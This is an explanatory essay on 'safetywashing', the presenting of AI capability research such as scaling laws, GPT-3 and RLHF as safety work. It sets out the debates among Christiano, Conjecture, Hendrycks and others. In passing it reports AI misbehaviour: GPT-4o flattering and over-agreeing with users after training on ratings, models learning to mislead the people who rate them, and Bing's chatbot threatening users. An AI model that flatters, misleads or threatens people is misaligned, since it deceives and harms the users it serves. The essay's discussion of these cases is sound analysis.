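# Counting capability work as safety work, and the incentive risks it brings

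## What does it mean to count capability work as safety work?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of a system. Most AI research instead tries to make systems better at things people want from them, such as answering questions, writing software or planning. The two overlap a good deal. A method that stops a model from making dangerous mistakes may also make it a better product, and researchers may want to have a capable model before they study how such models fail. Companies, researchers and funders have presented many projects as safety work even though they also make AI more powerful. Examples include training chatbots on human ratings, building AI tools for defence against attacks, developing AI forecasters and testing models for dangerous abilities. The label matters because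 it influences who gets money, jobs and public trust.

### Capabilities, safety and side effects

General capabilities are broad abilities, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and coding, that make a model more useful for almost any task, including harmful ones. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the examples of a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its decisions over a series of steps. Capability work is research or engineering whose main effect is to raise these abilities. Safety work is research or engineering whose purpose is to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. A single project can be both, because capability work is defined by its effect and safety work by its purpose.

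More capability does not by itself mean more safety. A smarter model can avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone directs it badly. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a distinction from ethics between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the problem with three models. Suppose a researcher wants to improve on model A by some measure of safety, such as how well it detects inputs unlike those it was built for. Model B scores higher on that measure but is otherwise no more capable than A. Model C also scores higher, but it is more capable across the board. B is more clearly an improvement in safety, since C's extra capability could help or hurt. They call C's general gain a capabilities externality, meaning a rise in general capabilities that a safety project causes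 as a side effect.

Capability work and safety work can each advance the other. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness. Conversely, teaching a model what its users prefer tends to make it more intelligent, because users prefer intelligent models. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask that safety research improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway, but they do not regard capability gains as bad in themselves.

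Progress that meets this standard is called differential safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as technical improvement that benefits a system's safety disproportionately, compared with its other properties. The paper contrasts AI with ordinary computing, where engineers can usually tell a faster program from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as capability and safety are in AI, someone could pass off a speed-up as security research. The standard also requires a counterfactual comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the project. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and many disagreements about particular projects stem from different guesses about it.

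### Bostrom's principle

The idea of steering the order in which technologies arrive is older than the present AI industry. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that with something like self-replicating nanobots, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral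 for security, unless countries "we identify as responsible" made them.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technologies to ideas and applied it to AI. According to the entry on *differential intellectual progress* at LessWrong, a forum for much of the debate about AI risk, they wanted AI safety to progress faster than AI capability, so that safe superhuman AI would come before unsafe superhuman AI.

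On their version, safety has to advance faster than capability. Bostrom's own list of technologies worth promoting, however, includes superintelligence. He granted that superintelligence had dangers, but thought humanity would have to face them at some point whatever it did, and that an early superintelligence could reduce other risks. It could advise on policy, for example, or shorten the period in which dangerous nanotechnology existed without adequate defences. *Existential Risks* therefore contains both the principle that critics of capability work now cite and an argument for capability work as risk reduction. That argument is weaker if delay would make superintelligence itself less dangerous by giving safety research time to catch up. Bostrom's comparison gives no weight to this benefit.

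### Where the word "safetywashing" comes from

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in a 2022 LessWrong post of the same name. He adapted it from "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. He opened with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. By his account, Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though he warned that the figures came from a book with an obvious slant.

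His other, milder case was hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels. Scholl guessed that the signs help the environment a little and that some of the people behind them sincerely care, but he suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if water cost less. The word he was borrowing thus already covered useful acts by honest people, as long as an incentive was much of the reason for them. He expected the same in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. As the field attracted more resources and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were.

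Scholl thought this had begun. A new company planned to train transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to use every API in the world. An API is an interface through which one program operates another. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the reasoning, the project would collect feedback about people's preferences and let AI systems take the actions in the world that people often wish they could take. He guessed that it would harm safety. But he had spoken to nobody at the company, knew its plans only from its website and allowed that he might be missing something, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as evidence against the company.

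Scholl may not have been the first to use the term. One commenter recalled hearing it a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl had searched for it before posting and found little.

A similar post, *Beware safety-washing*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023; its writer noticed Scholl's only after drafting it. It defines safety-washing more broadly, as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company. A company can do that without any research, for example by showing off a safety team to journalists while giving it little power. The writer feared that words would lose their meaning, that people would join or fund harmful projects by mistake, that the public would relax too early, and that companies with a reputation for safety would have less reason to earn it.

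### Labels, mixed effects and means to an end

Charges of safetywashing often run together situations that call for different evidence.

A safety label is false when the project it describes does no more for safety than a general improvement in the model would have done. To establish this, a critic has to compare the description with the work. The description can be false even if the person who wrote it believed it.

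A project that advances both safety and capability can be labeled accurately. Its researchers may say openly that their method is dual-use, meaning that it can reduce harm but can also cause or hasten it. The disagreement is then about how much the project adds to safety, how much it adds to capability, and how soon others would have produced the same capability. A project with an accurate label may still do more harm than good.

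People also defend some capability work as a means to safety. They may concede that the immediate result is a more powerful system, but argue that they need that system to, for example, study dangers that weaker models do not have. This argument has some merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?*, while making a different argument, that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that exist.

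Hendrycks and Mazeika still reject this defence. They argue that many neglected and tractable safety problems need no new capabilities, while capability research is not neglected. Safety researchers can let the rest of the field build stronger models and then study those. Hendrycks and Mazeika are also unpersuaded that a well-intentioned organisation must race ahead of its competitors. They doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and argue that even if someone could, putting the same resources into safety research might reduce risk more.

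Readers have put this objection to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. One of its researchers, who posts on LessWrong as evhub, asked readers of the thread *evhub's shortform* what the company should do differently. One reader wanted Anthropic to justify each push at the frontier of capabilities with substantial progress elsewhere. Another thought it should not push at all. This reader wrote that if the company believed it had to speed up an arms race to do alignment research, it should be very sure that it had no alternative. The reader's personal estimate of the chance that this belief was true was below one half. The defence of pushing the frontier for safety's sake depends on whether researchers could learn the same things from models that others were going to build anyway, and on how much time the company's own push takes away.

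### Does safetywashing require intent?

In August 2025 there was an argument on the same page about the Anthropic Fellows programme, which Anthropic describes as funding and mentorship for engineers and researchers who investigate some of its highest-priority safety questions. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. A commenter objected that two papers from the latest round were not primarily about safety. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* showed that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer, and only part of it concerned a risk such as self-preservation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a way to train models on tasks for which nobody has supplied correct answers. The commenter considered this one of the most capability-improving things anyone could research.

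The case for the second paper was that its method raised scores for truthfulness and for helpful, harmless behaviour, and that it might help people supervise models on tasks too hard for them to check. The critic objected that the truthfulness test mainly measures whether a model gets the answer right where people commonly hold a misconception, and that the other test can hardly detect harmfulness because it consists almost entirely of innocuous requests. The critic added that the method works by making a model's answers consistent with one another, and a model with bad goals can be as consistent as one with good goals. Another participant thought the supervision argument plausible overall, though it relied on the unproven hope that a model trained for consistency would settle on the intended behaviour.

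A defender of the programme argued that even if the critic was right, one project in six being off the subject and another being dual-use seemed a good ratio. The defender said that research often ends up somewhere other than planned, and estimated that the world was investing about thirty times as much in AI capabilities as in safety. The critic then asked whether promoting capability research as safety research wasn't a central example of safetywashing, and later added that the researchers had probably not done it on purpose.

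That addition started the dispute over the word. The defender held that safetywashing, like greenwashing, begins with a desire for good publicity and produces research by people who mostly do not care about the risk. On this view, intent was part of the meaning, so "accidental safetywashing" made as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. Another participant, who knew several of the people involved and was confident they were sincere, saw the charge as an attack on their motives. This participant argued that if the papers were a mistake, they could simply be called "bad safety research", and that honest error was a simpler explanation than corruption.

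Their opponent replied that greenwashing rarely involves conscious scheming either, because people rationalise. A scientist at a tobacco company, for example, can believe his own statistics. On this view, research at an AI company is safetywashing if financial and reputational incentives have distorted it so much that its errors tend to favour the company, or if those incentives explain the research better than concern about risk does. Nobody has to be aware that this is happening. Another commenter added that people who make risky engineering look respectable are responsible for doing so, even if they have talked themselves into it. One participant thought that showing researchers the effects of their work would help more than blaming them, because people who feel accused stop listening.

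A fair objection to the tobacco comparison was that many safety researchers joined the field because they feared AI, often years before an AI company hired them, and that some would surely have resigned and said so if they were knowingly misleading the public. The reply was that many fellows have no such history, and that nondisclosure agreements make researchers' silence weak evidence that they are being honest.

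The two definitions require different proof. Outsiders can seldom verify conscious intent. A bias towards the employer can be established only over many projects, so two disputed papers in a round of six are not enough. Testimony that the researchers are sincere does not refute such a bias, because sincere people can have it. Common usage does not settle which definition is right. Ren and colleagues, who apply the word "safetywashing" to benchmarks whose scores rise with general capability, do not require intent. They mention motives such as publicity and grants, but they also describe "safety by association", in which a paper counts as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it.

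### How broad is safety?

All of this presupposes some agreement about what safety work is, but people agree less than their shared use of the term suggests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a very broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. On this definition, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Research on bias, privacy and misinformation therefore counts, just as work on catastrophic risks does. They prefer this to two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that both exclude research that would reduce harm, and that neither explains why the field's central subjects belong together.

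Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the complaint that such a definition includes everything. It excludes, for instance, research on the legitimacy of power exercised through AI and research that uses AI to help people flourish, since neither aims to prevent harm. But it includes much work that also raises capabilities. They themselves count fine-tuning models on human preferences as safety work, and they accept that one piece of work can belong to several disciplines.

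This definition makes the safety label easier for mixed projects to get, and less informative. A project qualifies if it sincerely aims at safety, however large its side effects on capabilities. Funders and institutions weigh safety against capability only later, when they set priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want them to rank projects by how much each is expected to reduce harm. A capability side effect that hastens or enlarges some danger would then count against a project, but the project would still be safety work. The definition is also hard for outsiders to apply, because they usually learn a project's aim from the people who want the label.

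Whether a company appears to be safetywashing depends on how broadly safety is defined. *Beware safety-washing* lists, as one trick a company can use, talking about "safety" when it means that its AI is unbiased and not hateful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count work on bias and hate speech as legitimate safety work. They worry instead about developers who reserve the word for future catastrophes, which lets them talk about safety while resisting effective regulation of the systems they already sell.

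## Did OpenAI's safety researchers speed up language models?

Two of the longest-running disputes about mixed projects concern the same small group of people. In the late 2010s Dario Amodei built up a safety team at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that hoped to reduce risks from AI. Amodei and his colleagues measured how language models improve as they get bigger, led the training of GPT-3 and worked out how to train such models on people's preferences. Several of them left to found Anthropic in 2021. They have presented this work as a contribution to safety, while critics hold it partly responsible for the race to build more powerful AI.

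### Why a safety team built bigger models

In a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, its co-founders recalled why they had scaled up language models. One said the whole reason was that the models "weren't smart enough" for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Another said the safety team did the scaling work because its members thought that forecasting AI trends would get people to take them, and safety, seriously. The founders also described a worry at the time that AI would become very powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with people. They hoped language models would avoid this problem, because a language model has to pick up much of what people leave unsaid.

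Evidence from the time supports the first of these motives. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, tried that year to apply human feedback to a language model with his colleague Alec Radford, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao, who later wrote a book about OpenAI, that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. The founders' explanation therefore predates ChatGPT. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, the scaling project can reasonably be counted as safety work, although its main effect was to raise general capabilities.

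### From scaling laws to GPT-3

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues, Amodei and Radford among them, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan and his colleagues trained many models of different sizes, on different amounts of text and with different amounts of computation. Loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, in each of these quantities, provided that the other two did not hold the model back. For the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside a network) the curve was

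L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076,

where Nc is a constant. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has a loss about 16% lower. Some of the curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the depth and width of the network made little difference. Kaplan and his colleagues also concluded that a developer with more computing power should spend most of it on a larger model and comparatively little on more text. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revised that advice in 2022 in favour of more text.

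Before paying to train a larger model, a company could use these curves to estimate how much better the model would perform. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the results helped justify GPT-3, and the same team led its training. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. It could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

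The forecasting motive does not explain publication well. Amodei's team could have used the curves to warn officials and colleagues privately. Publishing them also showed competitors how much a bigger budget would improve their models. But a warning based on secret data would have persuaded fewer people, and part of the finding was already public. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had reported power laws for several kinds of deep learning, including language modelling.

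People outside the safety team also wanted larger models. Radford, who was not a safety researcher, had led work on the first GPT in 2018, using the transformer design that Google researchers had published the year before. By Hao's account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers. Greg Brockman, another of its leaders, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, favoured the most ambitious option. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand graphics chips. Amodei proposed to use them all at once for a single model, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a large experiment. Some colleagues argued for smaller steps. Amodei answered that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the model immediately, which would give it time to deal with the dangers. OpenAI opened GPT-3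 to selected customers in June 2020, within weeks of describing it.

OpenAI's safety team probably did make very large language models arrive sooner, though estimates of how much sooner range from very little to several years, and they are guesses. Language models were already growing before GPT-3. Nvidia had trained one with 8 billion parameters in 2019, Google one with 11 billion in the same year, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in early 2020. That growth would very likely have continued, but GPT-3 was ten times the size of the largest of these, and Hao reports that it led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. She also reports that Google's executives would not pool their computing power for one giant model, as their head of research wanted, until ChatGPT alarmed them. This account needs some qualification, since Google trained PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, before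 ChatGPT came out.

Christiano has written that the best argument that safety researchers did harm concerns their role in training language models rather than RLHF. Even so, most of the public dispute has been about RLHF.

### How RLHF works

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. If someone types a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF is one way to make the model do what the user wants. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and others showed that it could train agents to play video games and control simulated robots, even though people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

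The standard example for language is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* in 2022. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or imitation learning, and involves no reinforcement.

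The contractors then compared answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, and every ranking yields a set of pairs in which one answer beat another. The researchers used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer a score r. If a contractor preferred answer A to answer B for the prompt x, the loss for that pair is

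−log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer A. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 when A scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 when A scores two points lower, so training pushes the scores into the order that people chose. A score has no meaning by itself because the loss depends only on the difference between scores.

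In the last step the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. The reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint will find nonsense that it happens to rate highly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty, so that the quantity to maximise was

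r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it after imitation learning. The penalty grows when the new model gives high probability to answers that were unlikely under the earlier one, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### What InstructGPT gained

Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time, or about 71% when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning step took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

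Some of the gains were in safety. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the information in the prompt, it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. Training had also made it better at following instructions of any kind, including harmful ones, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text.

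InstructGPT was therefore both better aligned with its users and a far better product. RLHF made the 1.3-billion-parameter model's existing abilities easier to use, and the finding about that model does not mean that RLHF added a hundred times more knowledge. Preference ratings cannot separate better alignment from more usable abilities, and Ren and colleagues later found that benchmarks of human preference also track general capability.

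### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He claimed mostly indirect benefits. He had wanted to study more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. These methods also depend on learning from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought such learning was impractical for mundane reasons. He also believed that researchers learn more about how a simple method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that few people would care about hypothetical failures of a method nobody had tried.

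Anthropic similarly credits the earlier work on RLHF with making possible its own later research on debate and Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles, replacing much of the human labour. The claim is technically plausible because Constitutional AI keeps the reward model and the reinforcement step from RLHF and changes where the comparisons come from.

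Christiano thought the downsides of the RLHF work were small. He believed that imitation learning worked nearly as well and that companies could fix the obvious problems with cruder techniques. He expected RLHF to matter more to profits over time, but thought others would have developed it by then anyway. He also expected the side effects of safety research to be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few, are not trying to speed up AI, and work in a field where extra people bring diminishing returns. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, but not the top ten, and that it had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

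He also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, a gap between what models can do and what people believe they can do. People would underestimate AI for longer and then correct their views more abruptly. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he valued a gradual approach to that point more than a delay now.

One commenter saw a contradiction in this, writing that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, then Christiano's work made no difference for good or ill. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal in science. This is reasonable, but it applies to products as well as to safety research. If OpenAI's early start on RLHF gave researchers extra years to work on debate, it may also have given companies extra years to sell chatbots. The defence works only if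 the head start helped safety more than capability, and the claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway does not show that it did.

### Was ChatGPT worth ten billion dollars of capability research?

The most persistent critic in that discussion estimated that ChatGPT's release had the same effect as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, since it seemed to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic also recalled telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, while they replied that it would not.

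Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but he and the critic were using different totals. The critic put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring artificial general intelligence one or two weeks closer, and that the ChatGPT release had brought it one to four weeks closer overall. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the new money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence. The critic was even more worried about the number of companies that had joined in, which would make regulation harder.

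These numbers are rough guesses, but they narrow the dispute. Both sides ended up estimating the speedup from ChatGPT as a whole at weeks or months. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF.

Christiano thought that good imitation learning would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. He pointed out that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and that its underlying model had improved considerably since 2020. The public had not noticed this improvement until ChatGPT made it visible all at once. The critic replied that RLHF gives a company much finer control, especially over what a chatbot must not say, and that embarrassing remarks had ruined earlier chatbots.

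In the InstructGPT experiments, a well-chosen prompt improved GPT-3, imitation learning improved it further, and RLHF worked best. This supports Christiano to the extent that much of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI also sold two models that differed mainly in whether they were trained with reinforcement learning. It trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. But the two models may also have differed in their data, and average performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave.

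In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some of its users. The critic took it to be the best a company could do without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another participant objected that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not, so a careful company might have done much better by imitation alone. Outsiders were guessing that the chatbot had been trained without RLHF.

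According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* (January 2023), OpenAI had offered the model behind ChatGPT to developers for about ten months. Altman had expected one of them to build a chatbot on it, and had urged them to, but nobody quite did. This supports Christiano's view that the interface mattered more than the training method. It also weakens the assumption that somebody will always do the obvious thing. However, a reader of the transcript added that OpenAI had long forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots, which would explain much of the developers' reluctance.

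### Would others have done it anyway?

Conjecture, an AI safety company, disputed this assumption in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), arguing that markets find every opportunity only when many well-informed people compete to do so. Before ChatGPT, there were few researchers at the frontier of machine learning and little commercial pressure on them, so even an easy step like RLHF might have come later. Conjecture also argued that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration in this way, the accelerations would add up.

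Conjecture's other objection was that progress compounds, so a small advance today can greatly shorten the time until a "lethal" AI. It illustrated this with a graph of AI progress as an exponential curve. Raising the curve slightly at an early point made it reach the lethal level much sooner.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* showed that Conjecture's graph does not support this. Suppose that capability C grows in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC. A discovery that multiplies capability by m then brings every later milestone forward by (ln m)/k, the time the rest of the field would have needed for the same gain. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that doubles it saves one year, however early it comes. The "small" step in the graph saved a third to a half of the time remaining.

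Conjecture had meant the graph as an illustration, and its defenders in the discussion offered another. If a discovery attracts $2 billion and that sum grows by 20% a year, it will reach about $12.4 billion after ten years. That is true, but total investment also grows in the meantime, so the 20% growth doesn't shift the date of any milestone any further.

The commenters' result holds in every model where the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. It fails when a discovery also changes how fast the field grows afterwards, for example by drawing in companies that would otherwise have stayed out. Critics say ChatGPT had this effect, so Conjecture may be right about some releases, although its graph is not evidence for that. To apply the objection to RLHF, one would have to show that the method brought in new competitors, which depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT.

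Conjecture was also unconvinced by the argument about overhangs. It argued that closing the gap between what models can do and what people know they can do requires someone to discover or publicise capabilities, which companies then build on. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, only a small circle of enthusiasts around a text-adventure game knew the technique. Once it became widely known, companies began to train models to do it. A commenter replied that nobody denied this drawback. Christiano's point was that there is also a benefit, and the two have to be compared. Closing an overhang does more good than harm only if others would soon have closed it anyway and closing it early does not attract much more investment. Both conditions are hard to confirm beforehand.

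Conjecture also wanted a higher standard of proof for all such arguments, because capability work brings investment, publications and prestige, so people will find reasons for it more readily than reasons against it, and because a single group can go ahead without anyone's consent. One commenter who had worked in two alignment groups did not recognise these incentives, and thought safety researchers had put far more effort into arguments for caution. The worry still seems fair for researchers at companies that sell the resulting models, and their own sense of their motives is weak evidence against it.

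### Does safety research need frontier models?

RLHF at least began as research on a safety problem. Building a larger model to study it is different, but Anthropic has defended that too, for four main reasons. Its most serious concerns may arise only in systems close to human ability. Methods such as Constitutional AI and debate work only with large models. Researchers need to see how safety techniques change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

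Anthropic concedes that this creates a difficult trade-off, since safety-minded research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It says it generally does not publish its capability research. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

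Altman drew a closer connection in the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, where he called capabilities and alignment "almost the same thing" and said that progress on each had helped the other. A commenter rejected both this remark and the case for scaling up in order to do safety research. The commenter is almost certainly Christiano, because one of the replies credits him with the early work on human feedback.

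The commenter held that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of ability, and that getting there faster does not help because the weaker systems were never going to kill anyone. The commenter still defended RLHF and work on reliability, arguing that giving up every safety method that makes AI more useful would mean abandoning realistic approaches for a small delay. The commenter estimated that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored their side effects on capability, overall progress would speed up by less than 1%. Because this estimate covers their combined effect, it also bears on Conjecture's fear that many small accelerations would add up.

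The writer thought deliberate scaling was worse because its purpose is to increase capabilities, so the gain is larger. It is also easier to postpone. Much of the value in studying a more powerful model early comes from being the first to collect easy results, which will be just as easy to collect once such models exist anyway. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, the writer wanted safety researchers to wait for such models instead of building them. The writer called the question complicated but found OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposing arguments unpersuasive. The writer also thought that safety-minded people had accelerated AI mainly through GPT-3, because they had seen before others that spending money on larger models worked better than clever ideas and had deliberately acted on it.

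This position is more consistent than it may look, because it accepts acceleration as a side effect but objects to it as a means. Its weak point is that outsiders can question a finished model through an interface but usually cannot inspect its parameters or change its training, and some of the work Anthropic describes requires both. Safety researchers therefore have a good reason to work at a company with frontier models, but the company has a weaker reason to advance the frontier, since a developer slightly behind the leader could do nearly the same research. Anthropic's conduct with the first Claude fits this reasoning better than its general argument does, and the comment presents that conduct as exemplary.

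Opinion on Anthropic was less settled. One commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* thought that Anthropic's work hastened AI, but less than OpenAI's did, and that Anthropic had a more credible claim to be safer than its rivals. The commenter expected the overall effect to be good but was too uneasy about such a plan to take part in it.

### What human feedback contributes now

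RLHF is less central to new abilities than it was in 2022. Companies now also rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a known answer or a set of software tests, replaces human preference. When the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced its R1 models in January 2025, it reported that this training alone had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek used preference-based reward models at a later stage to make the finished system more helpful and less harmful. In 2026, *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* listed larger models, better algorithms, better data and RLVR as the sources of current progress. The list does not include training on preferences, although the better data come largely from skilled people whom companies pay to write annotated examples.

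Human feedback still shapes how a model treats its users, and can make the model less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had led its GPT-4o model to flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Christiano had acknowledged this kind of risk. A model that learns to earn high ratings may learn to mislead the people who give them.

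The newer evidence supports Christiano's claim that RLHF does little for the abilities most relevant to catastrophe. However, DeepSeek's training algorithm is a variant of PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. It keeps a penalty for drifting from an earlier model but replaces the reward model with an automatic grader. Part of what OpenAI's safety researchers learned about reinforcement learning on language models therefore helped raise mathematical and programming ability, an effect that none of the 2023 estimates of RLHF's downsides included.

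### Which of these claims can be checked?

Researchers could test whether imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF. They could take an open model of roughly GPT-3's ability, train one copy on excellent demonstrations and another with RLHF at equal cost, and compare the two on everyday requests and under deliberate abuse. The comparison under abuse matters more for the dispute, because a company decides whether to release a chatbot partly by how badly it can behave.

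Internal records could show whether other laboratories were about to adopt RLHF. Christiano's critic maintained that, apart from Anthropic, no laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. But DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Sparrow, had started OpenAI's team for human feedback on language models before he moved to DeepMind. Sparrow therefore shows that a second company was close behind OpenAI, but not that it would have built such a chatbot independently. Plans to use RLHF at a laboratory with no such connection would be much better evidence that others would have adopted it anyway.

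Comparing investment before and after November 2022 can put rough limits on the effect of ChatGPT, but it cannot separate the contributions of the training method, the interface and the better underlying model. The estimates of time are the hardest to test, because whether OpenAI's safety researchers brought dangerous AI closer by a few days or by several years depends on what Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's other leaders would have done without them.

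## Is AI built for defence safety work?

OpenAI's safety researchers argued that they needed stronger models to study. Developers of defensive AI argue instead that some capabilities protect people more than they endanger them, so building those capabilities early makes the world safer. Strategists call the relative ease of attacking and protecting something its offence–defence balance. A vaccine shifts the balance towards the defender because it helps a country survive an outbreak but is of little use in starting one. AI companies have taken this idea furthest in cybersecurity, which is a hard test because the same skill finds software flaws for defenders to repair and for attackers to exploit.

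### Technologies that favour the defender

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned Bostrom's principle into a set of categories in *Differential technology development* (2022). They suggest delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself so that it does less harm. A defensive technology protects people from a risky technology that others still use. A substitute offers a similar benefit at lower risk, as low-emission energy does when it replaces fossil fuels. In AI, a method that stops a model from helping criminals would be a safety technology, a filter against AI-written scams would be a defensive one, and a narrow model that replaces a general one would be a substitute.

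The principle only works if somebody can foresee or recognise what a technology will do and can also influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. A model that finds security flaws is defensive when a program's maintainers use it but increases risk when criminals do, so the typology is better suited to classifying the model's uses than the model itself.

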